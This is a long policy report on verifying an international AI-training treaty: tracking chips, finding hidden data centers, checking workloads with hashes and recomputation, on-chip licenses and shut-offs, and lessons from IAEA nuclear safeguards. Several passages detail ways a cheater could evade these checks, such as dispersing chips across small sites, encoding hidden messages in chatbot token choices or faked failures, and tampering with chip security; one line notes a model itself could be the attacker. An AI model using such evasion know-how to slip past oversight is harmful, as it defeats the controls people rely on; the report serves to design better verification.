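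The table compares these findings with the judgments in the MIRI draft. The last column shows how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, using the draft's assumption that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visible signs | Ease of finding, in the MIRI draft | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 megawatts | Substations, transmission lines, large cooling plant | Easy | 3 hours |
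| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months |

A cluster of 1,000 chips might therefore escape notice and still break the treaty's main limit in less than two weeks. These power figures are for H100s. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so a site with the same computing speed will need less power and be easier to hide.

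The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes largely from Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. In his sample, the program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four is a small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody was trying to hide the data centers in the sample. With deliberate concealment, according to the paper, verifiers couldn't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

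Electricity records can help identify a data center in an ordinary-looking building. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data center's consumption stays nearly flat. Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and cold-storage warehouses also have nearly flat consumption, however. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, as well as millions of other businesses with similar power needs. A cheating state could also generate its own electricity or refuse to hand over the records.

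Hiding a data center underwater is harder than it sounds. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) concluded in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a cheating state would be more likely to build one underground or disguise it as a factory, though the risk of an underwater site isn't zero.

Investigators who use procurement records rely less on what a building looks like. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. From such a discrepancy,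 investigators can infer that somebody may be diverting chips and estimate roughly how many, but they still have to find the building.

An informant could tell verifiers where a secret data center is. Even a secret data center needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, and Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size the treaty covers. They argue that states would sign such a treaty only if many people were worried about AI, so some people working on a secret project would probably be worried too. That is plausible for a large project. A small one needs fewer people, and a government could choose them for their loyalty and threaten them with severe punishment. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, would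 reward and protect people who report export control violations.

### Why a high tracking rate can mislead

If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and verifiers have found 98.5 percent of them, they have missed 300,000. For comparison, OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2024 was about 386,000 H100-equivalents.

Networked together, the 300,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than an hour, and one a hundred times larger would take just under four days.

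If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is a rough estimate, the same hidden 1.5 percent would be 750,000, and the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a day and a half. To limit the hidden stock to 300,000, verifiers would have to find 99.4 percent of the total. The required percentage rises as the world makes more chips, so a treaty should set its target as a number of H100-equivalents. The size of the largest hidden cluster matters at least as much as the total hidden stock.

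A single site with 300,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 300 megawatts and would be very hard to hide. Satellites would be less likely to detect the same chips split across 300 sites of 1,000 each. Working alone, each site would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the largest training runs impractical, but it could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. If the chips were split across 3,000 sites of 100 each, a 10²⁴ FLOP run at one site would take four months.

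More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If each of the 300 sites had an independent 1 percent chance of being found in a given year, the chance that all of them would stay hidden would be about 5 percent. Finding one wouldn't necessarily lead inspectors to the others, but it would expose the violation. Dispersal is also a safeguard only if the sites can't work together. If developers learned to train large models efficiently over ordinary long-distance connections, 300 small sites could do much of the work of a large one without its cooling towers and transmission lines.

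## Inspecting data centers and checking what the chips compute

Once a data center is on the register, verifiers know where its chips are but not what they are computing. Finding that out is called workload verification.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips compute in *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale Neural Network Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023), and later designs build on his. Software inside each chip would save a copy of the model at intervals during training and compute a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips and check them against the company's account of the training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Shavit suggested doing these checks on a neutral group of computers that both sides trusted.

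### One data center from start to finish

Suppose a company registers a data center with 100,000 H100s and reports that the chips only run an already trained chatbot. Under the scheme that Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the company would have to declare the model, the code, and the questions and answers that passed through the system. For a training run, it would also declare the training data and the copies of the model saved along the way.

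*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company keep its records and the verifiers receive only hashes. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same hash, but changing a single character produces a completely different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. Devices on the data center's cables would compute hashes of everything that entered or left. The company couldn't secretly rewrite its records later, because the new versions wouldn't match the hashes.

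The verifiers then choose hashes at random, and the company has to produce the records behind them. The sample can be fairly small, however many records there are. If the company misreported 0.1 percent of its records, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one false record 96 percent of the time. If it misreported 1 percent, a sample of 320 would give the same chance of catching one.

The sampled records go to the trusted computers. To check a chatbot, the verifiers run the declared model on the same questions with the same settings and compare the answers. To check training, they start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the training that followed, and see whether they get the next saved copy.

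An honest company's results may not match exactly when verifiers rerun the calculation. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a word in the AI's answer. Verifiers can insist on software that always calculates in the same order, or they can tolerate small differences, which could let some cheating go undetected.

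A dishonest company might also forge a record that passes recomputation. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that only copies in a finished model hidden in the data. A company could also splice together pieces of different training runs, leaving so few suspicious joins that a random sample would probably miss them. Verifiers could make forgery harder by requiring the model to start from random values and the training data to be in random order. They could also check that each saved copy shows memorization of its most recent training data, as a real one should. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defenses, and a random order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

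Even a perfect match proves only that the declared work took place. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the verifiers compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. They look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, or for chips that use more power than the jobs require. This is difficult because the share of a chip's capacity in productive use varies widely, from below 1 percent to around 90 percent according to Baker and colleagues, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the software. If the company claimed that its chatbot used 40 percent of the chips' capacity when it could have used 50 percent, a fifth of the chips' time would be free for something else. That is equivalent to 20,000 H100s, which could complete a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

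When something doesn't match, the verifiers first ask for an explanation. They can then investigate that part of the facility, demand more intrusive checks, or require the company to pause some of its chips. Many anomalies will have innocent causes, such as hardware failures. A data center of this size would have about 48 unexpected hardware failures a day at the rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, and each could leave an incomplete record.

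Inspectors would still have to visit, since a recorder on one cable can't detect traffic on another. They would count chips, look for unregistered cables and wireless equipment, check the recorders' seals, and review security camera footage. Baker and colleagues also suggest visits during construction to make sure nobody adds a hidden room. The company's staff would accompany the inspectors throughout, as host countries' staff do in nuclear arms control.

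### Telling training from inference

The simplest violation to look for is training in a data center declared as inference-only. During training, thousands of chips work in step and combine their results, often about once a second, whereas during inference they process separate requests that arrive at irregular times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this rhythm is visible in the electricity use of a whole facility. Training produces a peak at one frequency, such as 0.9 cycles a second, and inference doesn't. But power equipment that suppressed a narrow band around that frequency, whether by accident or by the operator's design, would remove the peak and leave everything else looking normal.

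Software can also combine several signs, such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested such programs against operators who disguise their work. If a program mistook 5 percent of inference jobs for training, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 honest jobs. Researchers are therefore working on more detailed measurements, including those in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, including some made while training was hidden inside declared customer work.

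Another approach is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. This is meant to make training impractical but still allow inference, which usually needs less communication between groups. The limits are becoming less effective because some newer training methods need about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Startups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents.

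Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification a useful supplement but too coarse to establish compliance by itself. For example, a power meter may not distinguish AI research from other inference. If a treaty restricted research as well as training, verifiers would have to examine a sample of the questions and answers.

### Protecting secrets and trusting equipment

A trained model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and anyone who copies it can use it. The company will therefore want to be sure that recomputation doesn't give the verifiers a copy. The verifiers will also need assurance that the company can't tamper with the result.

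Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the building. The verifiers would supply and run the computers in an inner room. The company would guard the room around it, block radio signals, and search people for storage devices as they left. The model could go in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could come out.

Hashes of very short text can also leak secrets. Chatbots produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often send them to the user one at a time. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If the recorder hashed each token separately, and the rest of the message were predictable, the verifiers could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and look up each hash they received. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by hashing longer stretches of output. They calculate that ten tokens at a time would be enough, even against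 an attacker who spent a month guessing with a specialized chip.

Each side also has reason to distrust equipment the other has built. An American recorder in a Chinese data center might contain a hidden transmitter, and a Chinese AI chip might contain a circuit that falsifies its results when it detects an inspection. For the recorders, Baker and colleagues recommend simple designs that both sides have examined. Each side could then pick devices at random, take them apart layer by layer and compare them with the design under an electron microscope. But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so this would be slow and expensive for anything complicated.

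AI chips are complicated, so the verifiers would prefer to recompute on chips from suppliers they trust. The company would have to convert its code to run on them, and small differences in rounding would make exact comparison harder. The verifiers could instead imitate the company's chips in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

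### A design for recording traffic

Cankaya and colleagues' June 2026 paper proposes a way for two rivals to record a data center's traffic without either having to trust the other's processors. Their device would sit between the data center's internal network and the outside world. It would compute hashes and overwrite the parts of each message's address information where someone could hide a code. It would also release messages on a fixed schedule, so that nobody could send a code by varying the time between them.

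Some of the overwritten parts need random numbers, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Glass splitters on the optical fibers give both sides a copy of the light, so each can check what the other's equipment is sending but can't alter it.

The researchers haven't built the device. They tested a simulation written in Python, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that existing equipment already does each of the device's tasks separately at such speeds, and they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

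The cost of storage seems manageable. In the worst case considered, a data center with 100,000 H100-generation chips would send out 200 million tokens a second, each with about 200 bytes of formatting. The company would have to keep 1.26 million terabytes of records for each year of operation, which would require about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center, and more efficient formatting could greatly reduce the storage expense. Releasing messages on a schedule would delay them by 10 to 100 milliseconds.

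The device is meant to stop a company from getting the results of secret work out of the building. It doesn't prevent the work itself, and the company might still hide results in the chatbot's answers. A chatbot usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and whoever controls the choice can use it to encode a message. Verifiers can catch most of this by recomputing the answers. But if they tolerate small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. With 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

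Software that makes inference exactly repeatable could close this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software designed to do that with little loss of speed. The inspected company could also fake hardware failures and encode a message by choosing when each answer breaks off. This would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too little for a model, but a page of text is roughly 16,000 bits and could get out in about 16 days. If the secret work were research, one page describing a better training method might be all the company needed.

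The design also depends on information having no other way out of the data center. Cankaya and colleagues leave it to the building's security to block radio signals, signals sent through power lines, and signals sent by deliberately changing the heat. Their design also can't stop someone from sending hidden instructions into the data center inside ordinary customer questions.

### Six layers of verification

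A company has four main ways to cheat. It can lie about declared work, openly declare forbidden work and hope nobody notices, use declared chips for undeclared work, or keep a secret data center. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification, and they think each could in principle detect all four if states developed it fully. The technical layers need help from other measures to do this. The table shows what each layer contributes.

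| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False declarations and undeclared work; chips that refuse unapproved jobs would also make a secret data center useless | Flaws are hard to fix after manufacture |
| Recorders on network cables | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The most informative recorders would require redesigned hardware |
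| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Chips doing more work than declared, and declared results that nobody can reproduce | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that an informant knows about | A violator may use few people and choose loyal ones |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the other state's cooperation | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

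The network recorders in the table would go inside the data center, between servers or even between chips, whereas Cankaya and colleagues' device would sit at its edge. A recorder on one chip's connections would have to store a terabyte every second to keep everything, so it could keep only samples. Verifiers would also run safety tests on the trusted computers to catch declared work that breaks the rules. Neither recorders nor power meters would reveal a secret data center, so verifiers would need to track chips as well.

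The layers also make one another harder to evade. To defeat the security features in its chips, for example, a state would need engineers, who might talk to a foreign government. Many people work on a leading model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and the layers that rely on informants and interviews will become less effective.

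Anyone trying to cheat will look for the least protected route, so strong checks in one place don't make up for weak checks in another. For example, recomputing declared work, even perfectly, won't reveal an undeclared data center.

Limits as low as the MIRI draft's are harder to verify in large data centers. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They think recorders and sensors suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computing isn't a major concern. But 1 percent of a data center with 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days. To enforce a 10²⁴ FLOP limit in large data centers, verifiers would need far more precise instruments or would have to check individual jobs directly.

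### Controls built into the chips

On-chip controls are features of a chip or its basic software that report, limit or stop the chip's use. They could be more precise than outside sensors because they have direct access to the computation. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rated how close 20 mechanisms were to practical use. The controls that a treaty would need most still required research and had no working prototypes.

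| Control | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness, April 2026 | What a state that has the chip could try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metering | The operations the chip performs | A running total of FLOP | Needs research | Alter the software that reads the total |
| Signed reports | Measurements of the chip's software, and a new random number from the verifier | A report signed with the chip's secret key | Near-term for commercial use; needs research to resist states | Extract the key and sign false reports |
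| Expiring licenses | A signed permit for a fixed amount of time or computing | Normal operation until the permit runs out | Needs research | Reuse an old permit, or disrupt the check with a voltage pulse |
| Remote shut-off | A decision not to renew permission | A chip that stops or slows down | Needs research; political acceptance speculative | Bypass the circuits that stop the chip |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | All the data and instructions passing in and out of the chip | Signed claims about the work, or a refusal to run it | Needs research | Open the enclosure without setting off its defenses |

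Some of the technology for checking what chips compute already exists. Nvidia's H100 chips count their own operations, but Nvidia created the counters to help programmers find faults, and software can interfere with the counters. H100s can also sign reports about their software, and cloud customers use these reports to check that nobody has altered the software. Ansari thinks the reports are better suited to jobs on a single chip than to training runs on thousands.

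James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip to handle both licensing and shut-off. Each block would hold an allowance that fell as the chip worked, and would disable the part of the chip it controlled when the allowance reached zero. Ten thousand such blocks would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. If a license allowed 10²¹ operations, a chip performing 10¹⁵ a second would exhaust it in about 12 days, so a state that seized the chip could use it only for that long. Under another scheme, the chip would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed when the license expired.

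The chips wouldn't need a permanent internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can check its license offline and that somebody can deliver the renewal by hand.

The parties would have to decide who issues the licenses, since the issuer could shut down another country's AI industry. Petrie suggests requiring the approval of several independent parties. But if every government had to approve, any one of them could block everyone else's chips, and if a majority were enough, allies could outvote a rival. Baker and colleagues describe a milder option, in which each state licenses its own chips from a few known computers while the verifiers watch. The verifiers would learn how many chips were in use but couldn't stop any of them.

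Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the controls to a separate processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could record how much computing the chip did and which data it used, and sign a statement that the chip hadn't done certain kinds of work. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and think strong physical protection could take several years. How much the processor would slow the chip is still unknown.

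All these controls are weaker when the state that wants to cheat has the chips. Chip companies designed today's security features mainly for cloud computing, where several customers may share a machine. A government can take a chip to a laboratory, where it could fire a laser at the chip during a license check or rewire the circuits with an ion beam. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive. Inspectors would also have a good chance of catching it. If a state had altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip, though the inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration.

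A flaw that all the chips share is much more dangerous, because a state that discovers it might be able to exploit every chip at once. A state could also secretly insert such a flaw while designing or manufacturing the chips. Similar products have proved vulnerable. In 2020, researchers defeated a certified security component from Intel, and in 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in comparable technologies from Intel and AMD. Ansari therefore recommends designing chips to show evidence of tampering instead of trying to make tampering impossible.

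The attacker might also be an AI. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that existing proposals focus more on people who shouldn't have the chips than on a dangerous model running on them. A treaty against uncontrolled systems would have to cover both.

### Dependence on cryptography

Verifiers trust a signed report because only someone with the chip's secret key should be able to sign it. If a state found a mathematical way to forge signatures, it could produce false reports without opening a chip, and it could forge licenses in the same way. Traffic records have a similar weakness, because they are useful only if nobody can create a false record that matches a real hash.

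AI systems have started to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any system in use.

The attack on HAWK gives designers a reason to make sure they can replace a signature algorithm if it fails. It doesn't show that signatures from AI chips are unsafe. Petrie's off-switches, for instance, use a different algorithm, ECDSA. But an algorithm is difficult to replace if it is part of the chip's circuits, as ECDSA is in Petrie's design, because the parties might have to replace the chips themselves.

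### How soon the checks could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) considers which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states could use existing hardware to verify an agreement to pool AI resources. They could also verify agreements to share AI chips or knowledge of AI's risks, if they accepted the danger that the recipient might misuse what they shared.

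A treaty against superintelligence would require states to verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, which they couldn't yet do. Harack and colleagues, a team led from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, expected this to become possible within five years. States would need to install special-purpose verification devices in data centers and build a jointly checked facility for rerunning computations. The team was less confident that states could detect and respond to AI emergencies, rating this only as "maybe" after five years.

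This seems to conflict with the view of Scher and colleagues that a treaty would be technically sufficient today. The difference comes partly from their assumptions about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that the checks might have to cover military and intelligence work without revealing it. The MIRI draft would place inspectors at approved training runs and require the developer to submit its code. Ansari classifies physical inspection as ready to use, so parties willing to give up more secrecy could start sooner. Baker and colleagues likewise think that whistleblower programs and interviews could begin with little preparation, but they expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

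On-chip controls would take longer. Ansari relies on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If the companies began at the end of 2026, the controls would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI might shorten the design work, but companies would still have to manufacture the chips and replace the old ones. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

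Parties could add external devices to existing data centers without waiting for new chips. Precise measurements might require one device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would require far fewer, but the measurements would be less precise. Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years is the more relevant one for this approach. If the United States and China reached an agreement in 2029, as in Plan A's scenario, they would have to begin with inspectors, whistleblowers and whatever external devices they had developed by then.

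## How the task compares with nuclear safeguards

A treaty on superintelligence would use many methods from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have checked on secretive governments for about sixty years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

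### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Centrifuges can enrich uranium, or raise that share, to make reactor fuel, and a state can rearrange the same centrifuges to make weapons material. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it contains 20 percent or more uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel.

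The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one nuclear explosive. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing. These goals depend roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

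| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fresh or separated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

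Even these goals leave gaps. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making bomb parts weeks before the next one. Some critics say a bomb needs only an eighth to a half as much material as the IAEA assumes.

Each state declares its nuclear facilities and reports how much material they hold. Inspectors check the accounts by taking the stock at the start of a period, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with the stock at the end. If a plant began with 500 kilograms, received 200 and shipped 250, it should have 450. If it has only 447, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

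During visits, inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They make quick measurements of many containers to catch large thefts, and precise measurements of a random few to catch small ones. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container. If nobody has, its last measurement still holds. Inspectors also compare buildings with the declared floor plans, during construction and afterward.

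Fuel assemblies and other numbered items are easy to account for, because the missing amount should be exactly zero. Liquids and powders are harder, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and filters. At a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent (one standard deviation).

Suppose such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and balances its accounts once a year. A measurement error of 1 percent is then 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent or less, as the IAEA usually does, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kilograms. If the state stole 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6. Accounting alone can't protect a plant of this size, so inspectors also need the cameras, seals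 and sensors.

### The detection record

Until the 1990s, the IAEA mostly checked facilities that states had declared. While inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared facilities, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret ones. The world learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997 and that states can accept on top of their ordinary safeguards. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge factories and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these sites at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to visit almost any other location and wipe surfaces there for particles of uranium or plutonium. More than half of the NPT's non-nuclear states had accepted the protocol by 2023, but many had not.

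The protocol makes it easier to investigate a suspicious site, but someone still has to find it first. Baker concludes that the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which share information when they choose to. Inspectors help partly by adding credibility, since other countries have little reason to trust an accusation that rests on one government's secret evidence.

Nuclear accounting detected a discrepancy in North Korea's declaration, but the international response did not stop the country from building a bomb. Samples taken in 1992 indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea later left the NPT and tested its first bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* includes plans to stay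 ready to return "if and when requested".

Shipping documents helped the IAEA conclude that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor at Dair Alzour. Syria told the agency that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after an airstrike destroyed a suspicious building at the site.

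Iran is the current test of nuclear safeguards. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In July, the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's detection goal for such material was one month and that a check was overdue.

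In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. Kelly's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the accord required inspections, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them. By November 13, inspectors still hadn't returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A check due every month was therefore about 16 months late. The agency also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged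 nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

Baker's assessment of the whole record, which predates the events of 2025, is fairly favorable. Ordinary safeguards repeatedly missed secret facilities, although every program behind those facilities was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Safeguards with the Additional Protocol had no known major failures, but they had faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, too few to show that detection is reliable. A system that caught only 70 percent of violations would still catch three out of three about a third of the time. There may also have been violations that nobody knows about.

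### Inspecting great powers

The states that matter most to an AI treaty are the ones the IAEA inspects least. The five recognized nuclear powers let the agency check only selected facilities, and they can withdraw material from those checks. Safeguards cover only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. By contrast, an AI treaty would have to begin with close inspection of the United States and China.

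The arms agreements between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for that. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the 1972 agreements because it feared espionage, so each side relied on satellites and other national technical means. In 1987 it accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles. For the next thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the vehicles leaving it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries later agreed to inspections of long-range missiles too.

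Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms treaties. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other directly in 95 percent of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organization in nearly half of cases, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be difficult to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The MIRI draft combines the two approaches, with American and Chinese inspectors at training sites and a technical staff for the whole treaty.

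An international AI inspectorate would need reliable funding. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors and spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. But Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China, which owe 45 percent of the agency's whole budget, or roughly $250 million a year, have increasingly paid late. In June 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. If the same two countries funded most of an AI inspectorate, either could weaken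 it by paying late, without openly breaking the treaty.

### Chips and fissile material

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items. As with fuel assemblies, none should be missing. If a data center has declared 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,999, measurement error cannot explain the difference.

The work the chips do is much harder to account for than the chips themselves. Suppose verifiers could measure a year's work by 100,000 H100s to within 1 percent, the accuracy the IAEA expects when measuring plutonium at a reprocessing plant. The unaccounted-for computation could still be enough for about 30 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. Verifiers could therefore miss many violations even with an exact chip inventory.

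A state can build centrifuges in secret, as Iraq and others tried to do, but at present it cannot secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips. Secret production, the main weakness of early nuclear safeguards, is therefore less of a problem for chips, though secret stockpiles are a bigger problem than they are for nuclear material.

The number of large sites is manageable. In 2024 the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, close to the highest estimate of the number of data centers above 10 megawatts. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers used for the largest AI projects would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. This estimate excludes developing the verification technology and inspecting the far more numerous small data centers, which would matter under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's.

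Other differences favor the violator. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Uranium also has civilian uses, but an inspector can measure its enrichment and easily tell power-plant fuel at 5 percent from a stockpile at 60 percent. No physical test of a chip will show whether it was used last month to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

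Computing also leaves behind nothing like radioactive particles. A running data center gives off heat, but once the operator has shut it down and removed the records, the building holds little evidence of what the chips computed. A network of more than 300 monitoring facilities can detect nuclear tests from the sound waves, ground tremors and airborne particles that underground or atmospheric explosions produce, but AI development has no equivalent event to detect, because a training run ends with a file on a disk.

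A trained model is a file that can be copied, which undermines the logic of nuclear accounting. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves the owner 8 kilograms short, while copying a model leaves the original in place. The thief can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. A government can hand over plutonium for inspectors to weigh, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Verifiers therefore have much more reason to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes than to search for the resulting model.

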